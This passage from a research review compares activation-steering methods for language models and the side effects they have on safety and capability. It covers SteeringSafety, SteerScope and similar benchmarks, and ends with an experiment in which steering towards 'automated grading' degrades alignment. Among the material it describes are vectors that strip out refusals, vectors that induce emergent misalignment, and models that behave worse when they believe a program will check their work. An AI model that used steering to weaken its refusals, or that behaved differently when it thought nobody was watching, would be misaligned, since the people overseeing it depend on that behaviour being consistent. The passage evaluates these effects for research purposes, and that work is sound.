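Each test has only 100 questions, so most of these differences mean little. Nearly all of COAST's advantage over adding a vector must therefore come from something it shares with Slerp, not from its main new idea, the matrix Σ.

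COAST and Slerp both keep the activation's length unchanged. For both methods, Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the required alignment by the absolute value of each activation's original alignment with the steering direction. An activation with an alignment of 0.1 could therefore only end up between −0.1 and 0.1, so tokens unrelated to the behaviour hardly moved. Adding a vector has no such limit. A fair test of Σ would need a case where the penalties for moving in different directions vary enough for COAST and Slerp to give clearly different results.

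They also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, and conclude that J is a good stand-in for lost performance. But stronger steering raises J and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of steering strength would produce a similar correlation. This conclusion would be more convincing if J predicted which of two methods loses more accuracy when both have the same effect on the target behaviour.

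Σ also protects whatever is common in the text used to estimate it. Behaviours that rarely appear on web pages, such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting a mistake, contribute little to the average, so COAST may give little weight to disturbing them. Developers can choose different text, but then they have to know in advance which behaviours to protect. Researchers could test whether lower collateral damage means fewer side effects by comparing COAST, Slerp and ordinary addition on Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours, with each method set to have the same effect on the intended behaviour.

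### Before a forecast could replace testing

Direct testing is fairly quick for models of this size. Measuring all the side effects of one vector takes about three hours on a single graphics processor, based on the computing times that Ong and colleagues give. Checking fewer behaviours saves only scoring time, since the developer has to generate the steered replies anyway and can score the same replies on every behaviour. A forecast is more useful for choosing among hundreds of candidate vectors, or for a model so large that each test takes a lot of computation.

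For that purpose, a forecast of a vector's total side effects might be enough. The length of Wv_i had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with total side effects in the three models. Vectors with large side effects also tended to have a lower maximum strength. When Ong and colleagues controlled for this, the correlation persisted in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen but became too weak to be sure of in Gemma-3-4B. A developer could use the length of Wv_i to discard the worst candidates and test the rest.

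Replacing the final test is much harder, because the forecast would have to find nearly all the large side effects. Suppose a developer wants to check ten vectors for side effects on 40 behaviours each, and 40 of the 400 possible side effects are large. Checking only the 40 that the forecast ranks highest would find about eight of the large ones. Checking the top 200 would find about 26 and miss 14. If one of the missed effects made the model more willing to help with a dangerous request, skipping those tests would have been a mistake.

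The forecast would also need to predict the size of side effects, so that a developer could set a limit, such as half a point, and know which vectors are likely to exceed it. It would need to work for particular kinds of prompt too, because a vector that is harmless on average could still have a serious side effect with upset users. The matrix averages over six very different prompt sets, and the differences between sets were hard to reproduce. After Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining variation correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the Gemma-3-4B data. Researchers can't train a forecast to predict these differences until they can measure them reliably, which will take many more prompts per set.

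A proper trial would publish the forecasts before anyone steers the model. It should include trained vectors and SAE features as well as difference-in-means vectors, at least one model with far more than 12 billion parameters, and prompts unlike those used to fit the probes. People should rate some of the replies. Researchers should also compare the forecasts with a simple rule, because current evidence suggests it would be hard to beat. The rule predicts the size of each effect from the behaviour's average under earlier vectors, and the sign from cosine similarity. Researchers should judge both methods mainly by how many large side effects they miss.

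## When steering for one thing changes safety behaviour

Most of the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured concern style or helpfulness, such as how many examples a reply contains. Even a small change in safety behaviour matters more. Siu, Crispino and colleagues introduced a benchmark for such changes in *SteeringControl* (2025) and published an enlarged version, SteeringSafety, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

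### Nine perspectives and five methods

SteeringSafety uses 18 datasets to cover nine safety perspectives:

| Perspective | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining harmful requests |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting a text supplied in the prompt |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Inventing facts when the prompt supplies no text |
| Implicit bias | Relying on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions |
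| Explicit bias | Agreeing with toxic statements about a group |
| Social behaviour | Sycophancy, claiming human traits, favouring certain brands, and feigning friendship to keep the user talking |
| Reasoning | School-level and expert-level questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Believing common misconceptions, and changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it |
| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas and political opinions |

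Siu and colleagues mainly steered on the first five and measured what happened to the rest. They steered to reduce hallucination and bias, but also to reduce refusal, because researchers have mostly used these methods to remove refusals. Their refusal results therefore describe what else changes when someone removes a safeguard. They left out steering towards refusal because it tends to make a model refuse everything.

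The main tests cover Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the five methods add a vector at a whole-number strength between −3 and 3. CAA (contrastive activation addition) adds the difference in means, PCA adds the direction along which the training activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which differences between randomly paired activations vary most. The other two, DIM and ACE, also compute a difference in means, scaled to length 1 and called d here, but they don't add it:

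DIM: h' = h − (h · d) d

ACE: h' = h − (h · d) d + (μ⁻ · d) d

DIM removes the activation's component along d, while ACE sets that component to its average on the negative examples. For example, if d = (1, 0), the negative examples have mean μ⁻ = (1, 2) and the activation is (3, 1), DIM gives (0, 1) and ACE gives (1, 1).

If s is a model's score on a dataset before steering and s' its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1, the benchmark computes

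efficacy = average of (s' − s) / (1 − s)

entanglement = √(average of (s' − s)²)

Efficacy is averaged over datasets for the steered behaviour, and entanglement over datasets for other behaviours. Raising accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent gives an efficacy of 0.5, because that is half of the possible improvement. If two other scores change by +10 and −10 points, entanglement is 10 points, even though the mean change is zero.

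### Which targets disturbed what

The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models. The figure in brackets is the share that comes from changes for the worse, calculated from the squared changes. This share leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as worse.

| Affected perspective | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
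| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Steering barely changed reasoning, whichever behaviour it targeted, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have found almost nothing wrong. But steering the models to stop refusing requests also made them noticeably more sycophantic and more likely to feign friendship.

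Social behaviour is also the hardest perspective to score. Each of its tests has only about 110 prompts, and its judge, GPT-4o, agrees with people less well than the judges for refusal and hallucination do. Entanglement squares each change, so random errors add to it instead of cancelling out. But random errors should raise scores about as often as they lower them, so noise alone would put the harmful share near 50 per cent. For the effect of removing refusals on social behaviour, the harmful share is 99 per cent, so that effect can't be mostly noise. The effect of bias steering on hallucination could be, since its harmful share is 52 per cent.

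The averages probably understate the side effects of successful steering, because they include attempts that barely changed the target behaviour and may have had few side effects for that reason. In the standard setting, only DIM and ACE removed many refusals. The other three methods had almost no effect on refusals, but all five count towards the 12.9 points. Steering against bias never reached an efficacy of 20 per cent, and steering barely changed extrinsic hallucination in Gemma or Qwen.

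Steering for the same target also had different side effects in different models. Removing refusals made Llama agree with toxic statements much more often and do worse on moral dilemmas, but hardly affected Qwen on either. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In an extra experiment, Siu and colleagues steered towards better moral judgement, which worked well in Llama, but two of the methods also made it more biased. They hypothesise that overlapping directions cause these effects, which would explain why the pattern differs between models.

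Patterns were more stable within one model family. In Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, social behaviour was always the perspective most sensitive to removing refusals.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering tries to prevent side effects by leaving most prompts alone. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced the method, which uses a second vector, the condition vector c, as a detector:

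h' = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ

h' = h otherwise

The developer makes c from examples of prompts that should and shouldn't trigger steering, then picks the layer and the threshold θ that best separate them. Sometimes steering applies below the threshold instead of above it. Kasliwal and colleagues' detector checks the activations only once, while the model processes the prompt. This takes little computation, but the detector can't respond to anything the model writes later.

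Siu and colleagues compared steering with a filter, without one, and with a detector in place of the filter. The filter, which is part of the standard setting, rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Removing it made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. For refusal, using the detector brought entanglement back close to the standard level.

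Adding the detector hardly reduced efficacy. On the validation prompts for refusal, it changed each method's score by at most 0.6 points in all three models. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only minor entanglement.

Conditional steering did worse on bias. Siu and colleagues think that questions about bias look too much like ordinary instructions, so the detector fires too often. That fits the results for Gemma, where the detectors for implicit bias had F1 scores as low as 0.76 out of 1, but not those for Llama, where all five scored at least 0.96.

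A more likely explanation for Llama is that Siu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary open-ended instructions as harmless examples. A detector could separate these from the bias questions by the multiple-choice format alone, and would then also be triggered by the benchmark's other multiple-choice tests. Adding harmless multiple-choice questions to the examples would show whether this happened.

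Three of the 15 hallucination detectors did little or no better than a detector that fires on every input. The extrinsic hallucination data had 200 validation questions and 171 ordinary instructions, so a detector that fired on all of them would have an F1 of about 0.70. The three detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

Some side effects were severe even with a detector. When Llama was steered against intrinsic hallucination, it still complied with more harmful requests, showed far more explicit bias and did worse on moral dilemmas.

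### False alarms and misses

An example shows how detector errors become steering errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions, 100 of which tempt it to invent an answer. A vector against hallucination fixes 60 per cent of the invented answers it is applied to, but makes one in five replies more sycophantic. The detector fires on 90 per cent of the tempting questions and 5 per cent of the others.

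| | Always steered | Steered when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting questions steered | 100 | 90 |
| Invented answers fixed | 60 | 54 |
| Other questions steered | 900 | 45 |
| Other replies made more sycophantic | 180 | 9 |

Because the detector misses ten questions, six answers that steering would have fixed are left unfixed, and its 45 false alarms cause nine unwanted side effects. This is a good trade, since the developer loses a tenth of the benefit and avoids 95 per cent of the side effects on other questions. The detector does not prevent side effects on the tempting questions it correctly identifies, where steering makes 18 replies more sycophantic.

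The example also shows why a detector's published score can mislead. This detector has an F1 of 0.92 when tested on equal numbers of tempting and other questions. Its F1 falls to 0.77 on the chatbot's real mix, where the other questions are nine times as common as tempting ones and so produce many more false alarms.

False alarms do more damage when they are concentrated on one kind of question. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that a conditional refusal vector reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems to zero in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detector classified most of the problems as harmful, so the model refused to answer them. Yet in Kasliwal and colleagues' tests, the same method on the same model hardly ever refused harmless requests. Both results can be right, because a detector may work well on the harmless prompts in one test and fail completely on others.

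Conditional steering can't affect a prompt that its detector misses, however strong the steering vector is. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a detector often failed to fire, so conditional steering did little to reduce toxic text, especially in Gemma-2-2B, and raising the steering strength didn't help. Both of these papers propose a rival to conditional steering, which gave the researchers a reason to look for its failures, but a developer would need to look for the same ones.

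### Unrelated vectors and refusal

A vector can also change refusals unintentionally. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, ACL 2026) audited six models and found that contrastive vectors for other traits could make a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. The changes were usually below 15 percentage points on plainly worded requests but much larger on requests worded to get around refusals.

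Two of the audit's researchers then tried to repair the vectors. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for a direction r of length 1 and remove it from the steering vector:

v* = v − (v · r) r

They choose r to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests. The choice must also keep the steered replies close to those from the original vector and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of adversarial requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness.

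| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The third row helps to resolve a disagreement over whether a steering vector's similarity to a model's refusal direction predicts its effect on refusals. Li and colleagues found that the vectors that weakened refusals were those pointing away from that direction, at least in the five larger models, while Ong and colleagues found no useful relation. The two teams measured refusal on different prompts and made their refusal directions differently. Still, if overlap with the known direction were the main cause, removing it should have solved most of the problem, but in Qwen2.5-7B it hardly helped.

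On average, the repaired vectors kept 88 per cent of their intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and had slightly more effect than the originals in the other two models. Refusals of ordinary requests didn't increase, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by about four points at most. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one vector in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

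Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, so the repair probably pushes them somewhat towards refusal as well as removing a fault. It protects only refusals, so the repaired vector could still make a model more sycophantic or more biased.

The risk is greater when the vector comes from bad behaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made vectors from models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. They found that adding these vectors to the original Qwen3.5-27B produced harmful answers on many unrelated subjects.

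### Tests before use

Before anyone uses a steering vector, it should at least meet Li and Kasneci's conditions: the steered model should still refuse harmful requests, refuse no more harmless ones than the original model does, and show the intended behaviour. The harmless requests should include mathematics, code and anything else the model will be used for. SteeringSafety's results are a good reason to also test sycophancy, bias and moral judgement, even when the vector seems unrelated to them.

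Developers should run these tests on the model they plan to use, at every strength they might choose. If they will also subtract the vector, they need to test that too, because steering in either direction weakened Llama's refusals in Li and Kasneci's experiments. With conditional steering, they should test once with the detector working normally and once with steering forced on for every prompt, to see how bad a false alarm could be.

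Safety tests need enough prompts to find rare failures. If a steered model gives no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

Computing time is a weak reason to skip such tests on small models. Siu and colleagues estimate that making one vector and testing it on their whole benchmark takes one to three hours on a single graphics processor. However, the benchmark cuts off most replies after 64 tokens, so developers would have to add long conversations and tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

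Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. The limit should differ between tests, because a one-point rise in answers to dangerous requests is worse than a one-point rise in favouring a brand. One possible standard is to compare the vector with a prompt that produces the same intended behaviour. If the vector weakens refusals more than the prompt does, the developer should use the prompt.

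## SteerScope: comparing 23 methods across steering strengths

To compare the side effects of a steering vector and a prompt fairly, a study has to compare them when they produce the same amount of the intended behaviour, which it can't ensure if it tests each method at only one strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Haotian Yang, Huikang Jiang and colleagues tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same concepts, running most of the 23 methods at 14 strengths. Their test suite, SteerScope, starts from AxBench's concepts and scoring and adds tests of knowledge, safety, other languages and training data.

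### Fifteen measurements

Yang and colleagues used two Google models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. They had 72 contrastive pairs for each concept. Both replies in a pair answer the same instruction, unlike in AxBench.

Only one of the 15 metrics measures efficacy. For this metric, GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each reply expresses the concept. Eleven of the others measure side effects.

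| Side effect | Test |
|---|---|
| Straying from the topic of the request | GPT-4o-mini rating, 0 to 2 |
| Less fluent text | GPT-4o-mini rating, 0 to 2 |
| Loss of knowledge | MMLU |
| Belief in common misconceptions | TruthfulQA |
| Stereotyped answers when the text leaves the answer open | BBQ, ambiguous questions |
| Stereotyped answers when the text settles it | BBQ, unambiguous questions |
| Poorer language understanding | SuperGLUE |
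| Errors in easy mathematics | MATH, lowest level |
| Failure to follow precise instructions | IFEval |
| Answering harmful requests | JailbreakBench |
| Refusing harmless requests | JailbreakBench |

The last three metrics measure how much of the effect remains in other languages, how much remains with fewer training examples, and how much the effect varies with the choice of examples.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and average the results:

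composite = (1/11) Σ (loss on test j / range of test j)

If a method lowers the topic rating by 0.4 points out of 2 and MMLU accuracy by 10 percentage points, and changes nothing else, its composite side effect is (0.2 + 0.1)/11, or about 0.03.

### What a single score hides

SteerScope also computes AxBench's overall score, the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, topic and fluency. A reply rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and one rated 2, 0 and 2 scores 0. Two methods can have the same average score over replies but fail at different rates. A method that gets 2, 1 and 2 on all four of its replies averages 1.5, and so does one that gets full marks on three replies and scores 0 on the fourth.

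A score at one strength loses more. Take two invented methods, A and B, whose strengths a developer can raise until they reach a given efficacy:

| Efficacy | Composite side effect of A | Composite side effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Method A is better for a small change and method B for a large one. If one paper reports A at an efficacy of 0.5 and another reports B at 1.4, readers can't tell which to use, because B has both higher efficacy and more side effects. Yang and colleagues therefore plot side effects against efficacy for every strength they tested.

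### No steering method beat the prompt on both counts

In both models, no activation steering method was more effective than the main prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. The best method, all-layer PSR (which learns a direction and a gate in every layer), raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that scores on the eleven tests worsened by an average of 11 and 12 per cent of their range.

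The next table gives English results for 50 concepts. "Concept" is the rise in the concept rating, "instruction" is the fall in the rating for staying on topic, and "overall" is the rise in the harmonic mean, all compared with the unsteered model.

| Method | 2B: concept | 2B: instruction | 2B: overall | 9B: concept | 9B: instruction | 9B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.844 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 1.028 |
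| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.601 | 1.453 | 0.514 | 0.985 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.690 |
| All-layer PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.947 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 1.180 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.633 | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.879 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.615 | 1.150 | 0.412 | 0.854 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.346 |
| SAE feature | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.303 | 0.079 |

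On the 2B model, all-layer PSR added 37 per cent more of the concept than the main prompt did, but its instruction loss was more than four times as large. It would win on both models if judged by the overall score alone.

A developer might still choose all-layer PSR over the main prompt, because it reached higher efficacy and some developers may accept the side effects. Yang and colleagues also tested each prompt in only one form, so prompting has no curve here, even though the wording matters a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the main prompt separately for each concept, while the fixed prompt tells the model to work the concept in even where it makes no sense. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt put in more of the concept than any other method in the table but lost 0.514 points for straying off topic. All-layer PSR nearly matched its efficacy with less than half that loss. A prompt worded somewhere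 between the two might match PSR, but nobody has looked for one.

Several methods did much worse in SteerScope than in their inventors' tests. FLAS scored above prompting in every comparison that Jin and colleagues reported, but below it on both models in SteerScope. AUSteer, which Feng and colleagues tested mainly on questions with fixed answers, had no effect on how often the models expressed a concept. On the 2B model, ten of the 23 methods raised the overall score by less than 0.1. Some of these methods may suit other tasks, and retraining on new data can go wrong in ways that a method's inventors would notice. Still, a developer should give more weight to an independent test than to the inventors' own.

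At low strengths, some vectors had the side effect of slightly raising the 2B model's MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed these vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the improvement depended on the vectors' direction and was not a general benefit of small disturbances.

### From English to four other languages

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using requests in English, then kept it fixed for the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B-it. The last column is the overall gain in the other languages as a share of the gain in English.

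| Method | Concept, English | Concept, other | Instruction loss, English | Instruction loss, other | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 1.120 | 0.304 | 0.475 | 92% |
| All-layer PSR | 1.312 | 1.339 | 0.484 | 0.585 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.479 | 0.820 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.606 | 46% |
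| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 43% |

In Korean, most methods added the concept about as strongly as in English, but the replies got worse. Instruction loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods that had a large enough effect to compare, and loss of fluency grew for nine. With difference in means, for example, the replies contained as much of the concept as in English but lost more than twice as much relevance. A developer who checked only whether the vector still added the concept in Korean would have missed these losses.

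FLAS is the main exception, since its efficacy fell by more than half. It computes each push from the current activation, and a network that learned from English text may compute poor pushes for activations that were rare in its training. On the 9B model, its efficacy fell much less, from 1.150 to 1.011.

On the 9B model, all-layer PSR transferred to other languages as well as the prompt did. It kept 96 per cent of its English gain, and the prompt kept 95 per cent. High retention doesn't make a method useful if the gain is small. A linear probe kept 123 per cent on the same model, but its overall gain was only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in other languages.

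None of the judge's three instructions covers whether the reply is in the user's language, so a model that answered a Korean question in fluent English could get full marks.

### How many examples each method needs

A written prompt needs only a description of the concept, whereas most steering methods learn from labelled example replies. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and difference in means kept a fairly large share of their effect with only a few examples per concept, while all-layer PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples.

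The next table compares overall gains with 24 labelled replies per concept and with all 144. The two sets of results come from separate tests with different sampling settings. The prompt uses no examples, so the small changes in its gain show roughly how much the tests themselves differ.

| Method | 2B, 24 replies | 2B, 144 replies | 9B, 24 replies | 9B, 144 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
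| All-layer PSR | 0.628 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 1.180 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.913 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.798 | 0.095 | 0.690 |
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.346 |

All-layer PSR beats prompting only with enough data. With 24 replies per concept, it scores below prompting on both models, even on the score that favours it. LoRA barely works on the 9B model with this little data, perhaps partly because the same number of passes through a smaller dataset means fewer training steps. HyperSteer does well because it learns from many concepts at once, so it uses far more than 24 replies in total.

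Results also depend on which examples a method is trained on. Yang and colleagues drew five random sets of 24 replies for each concept and trained every method on each set. For all-layer PSR on the 2B model, the overall gain for a typical concept averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between sets. A comparison based on one small training set could therefore easily misrank two methods with similar gains on a given concept.

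### Possible biases in the comparison

Gemma-2-9B is small and more than two years old. In AxBench, prompting improved more than steering did on the larger model, so SteerScope may understate how well prompts work on current models. SteerScope also can't show whether steering works better on those models.

The single-layer methods all steered layer 20, which is 77 per cent of the way through the 2B model but only 48 per cent of the way through the 9B model. In AxBench, both difference in means and ReFT-r1 did clearly better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20, so SteerScope probably underestimates them on the 2B model. LoRA changed four layers, and all-layer PSR changed every layer. On the 2B model, single-layer PSR raised the concept rating by 0.784 and all-layer PSR raised it by 1.312, so the number of layers accounts for much of the lead.

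Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to score it, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. The effect is probably small, because they chose only one strength per method, using averages over thousands of replies, which chance affects little. Using one strength for all concepts is a bigger problem, and it makes steering look less effective than it is. Fan and colleagues found that the strengths that work vary greatly from concept to concept, and a developer would tune each vector separately.

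The judge is harder to rule out as a source of error. SteerScope relies on AxBench's check of GPT-4o-mini, in which five people each rated 30 replies. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and theirs correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as another person, but people often disagree about these replies. Averaging thousands of ratings evens out random disagreement but doesn't correct a consistent blind spot. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a blind spot in seven judge models, which noticed when a claim was broadened to cover more cases but largely missed it when a claim became more confident. If steering made a model overconfident, SteerScope's ratings might not show it.

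Because the composite weights all tests equally, it can hide a dangerous change. If a method made the model answer 55 percentage points more harmful requests and changed nothing else, its composite side effect would be 0.05, less than half that of all-layer PSR. The main result still holds under most other weightings. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8 per cent of them, nothing beat the main prompt on both efficacy and side effects. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few tests, this held in 89 per cent of cases on the 2B model and 92 per cent on the 9B model. A developer who cares mainly about one or two side effects should look at the scores for those directly.

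SteerScope tests full fine-tuning less thoroughly than any other method, because training a separate model for every concept takes so much computation. The test covers only 20 concepts, and the English and cross-language results use only 13 of them on one model and 15 on the other, so full fine-tuning's place in the ranking means little.

### What three other benchmarks add

#### One fixed strength under stress

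*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets each method's strength on separate calibration data, then keeps it fixed. To pass, a method must control the behaviour, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changes. This setup is closer to how a developer would use a vector, although, as Ding and colleagues admit, testing one strength can't show the whole trade-off.

SteerScope tested contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention in four models on multiple-choice questions about refusal. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate, which requires a high level of control, a clear improvement and stable results. Contrastive activation addition preserved general ability in all four models, while inference-time intervention failed to do so in any of them. Only contrastive activation addition in Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

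That last gate uses the worst result over all the changes to the prompt, which in all eight cases came from Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. With Base64, the probability of the target answer was between 0.46 and 0.51, about what you'd get by guessing between two options. The models probably couldn't read the questions, so failing the gate is weak evidence about steering. The gate also divides this result by the result on normal prompts, which rewards weak steering. Contrastive addition passed in Gemma-7B, where its result fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but failed in Llama 2 7B, where it fell from 0.77 to 0.51. Changes that left the text readable, such as giving the model a role, moved results on refusal and hallucination by between −0.15 and +0.13.

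#### From a broad aim to an exact word

Some concepts in AxBench and SteerScope are much more specific than others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests control at three levels of specificity. For example, a model might have to sound enthusiastic at the first level, show enthusiasm by celebrating at the second, and include the word "hooray" at the third. The table gives harmonic means out of 4 for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language features. Strengths for the steering methods were chosen using separate validation questions.

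| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matches prompting on broad aims but does very badly on exact wording. A vector raises the scores of many related words at once, which suits a general tone but not a rule that one particular word must appear. Difference in means does far better at the first level than it did in SteerScope. SteerEval's pairs may have helped, since the two answers in each pair differ in as few words as possible. Each domain has only eight concepts per level, so the small differences in the first column are not meaningful.

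#### Choosing the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which the simplest vector, difference in means, clearly beats a prompt. The task is to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in each of 32 languages, whatever the language of the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of replies in the right language and the relevance of those replies. Difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 67.7 for an instruction in English and 67.3 for one in the target language.

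Part of the vector's lead comes from weak prompts. Asking for English scored only 7.1, about what the model would score if it answered in English only when the question was in English. Leaving English out barely changes the averages, though, at about 84 for the vector and 70 for the English instruction. The vector also had the advantage of using ten million tokens of text per language, and its layer and strength were the best of those tried on the benchmark itself.

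The average also obscures differences between languages. The English instruction beat the vector in six of them: Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. For Maltese, the instruction scored 68.7 and the vector 15.6. Models are trained on little text in most of these languages, so they may lack a clear direction for each one. A vector seems to work well for a property that is broad, common in the model's training data and easy to illustrate with large amounts of text.

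### A specification for a fair benchmark

The benchmark should include broad traits and output language, where vectors do well, as well as exact wording and the public figures from *What Can We Actually Steer?*, where they do badly. Scripts should score the results wherever a rule can decide them, and people should rate a sample of the rest for every method.

For each behaviour, researchers would keep three separate sets: training examples, 50 prompts for tuning and 100 for the final test. They would run each method on the test prompts only once. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) already does something similar for mathematics, choosing settings on 60 problems and testing them on 280 others.

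Every method would get 30 tuning runs. Researchers could use them to try different layers and strengths for a vector, different training settings and scales for LoRA, and 30 different wordings for prompting. Testing the wordings would produce a curve for prompting, which SteerScope lacks. They should publish the number of labelled examples and the computing time next to each curve, and repeat the training with several sets of examples.

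To report the share of prompts on which each method makes the behaviour worse, the benchmark would need many replies per prompt. If ratings from 0 to 2 vary between replies with a standard deviation of 0.8, comparing ten steered replies with ten unsteered ones gives the change on one prompt with a standard error of 0.36. Fifty of each would reduce the error to 0.16, which is small enough to detect a fall of half a point. With 100 prompts and five strengths, that would require 25,000 steered replies per method and behaviour. Six methods and 20 behaviours would require three million, about twice as many as Fan and colleagues generated.

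Side effects on safety should have their own limits and should not be included in any average. It would also help to measure variety, as *MAxBench* (2026) does by checking whether a model steered towards animals mentions many different ones or repeats a few.

Testing steering on long tasks requires more capable models. Cai and colleagues tested it on 600 conversations in which the model had to use software tools over several turns. On Qwen3-8B, the best steering method succeeded in 10.5 per cent of them and prompting in 9.5 per cent, a difference of six conversations. On Gemma-2-9B the difference was one conversation. When a model fails at nearly everything, no method can show a clear advantage or do much damage. The benchmark should use a current open-weight model that completes at least half of the tasks without steering, keep the steering strength fixed throughout, and compare behaviour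 in the first and twentieth turns. SteerScope cut its judged replies off after 128 tokens, so it couldn't detect an effect that fades or builds up.

Finally, researchers should test the prompt and the vector together at every strength. *Steer Like the LLM* cites a theory that a prompt and a constant vector are two ways of changing how strongly the model believes a concept applies. If that is all they do, the combination should have the same side effects as a more forceful prompt with the same efficacy, and developers could rewrite the prompt instead. If the combination reaches that efficacy with fewer side effects than any of the 30 wordings, steering is worth adding to a prompt even where steering alone does worse than prompting.

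## What a vector means: the automated-grader experiment

A judge can check whether a vector represents apple trees by looking for them in the steered replies. It is harder to check a vector meant to represent a belief. Some researchers add such a vector to a model and treat any change in behaviour as an effect of the belief. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a research update posted online in 2026, uses this method to test whether a model behaves worse when it believes that a program will grade its work. The steered model did behave worse, but the belief may not have been the reason.

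### Steering towards an automated grader

The researchers made their vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 contrastive pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair set the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but one says that a script will check the answer and the other says that a person will rate it. The researchers recorded activations at layer 36 just before the model began to reason, took the difference in means, and added it at every token. Positive strengths push towards the automated grader and negative strengths towards the human one.

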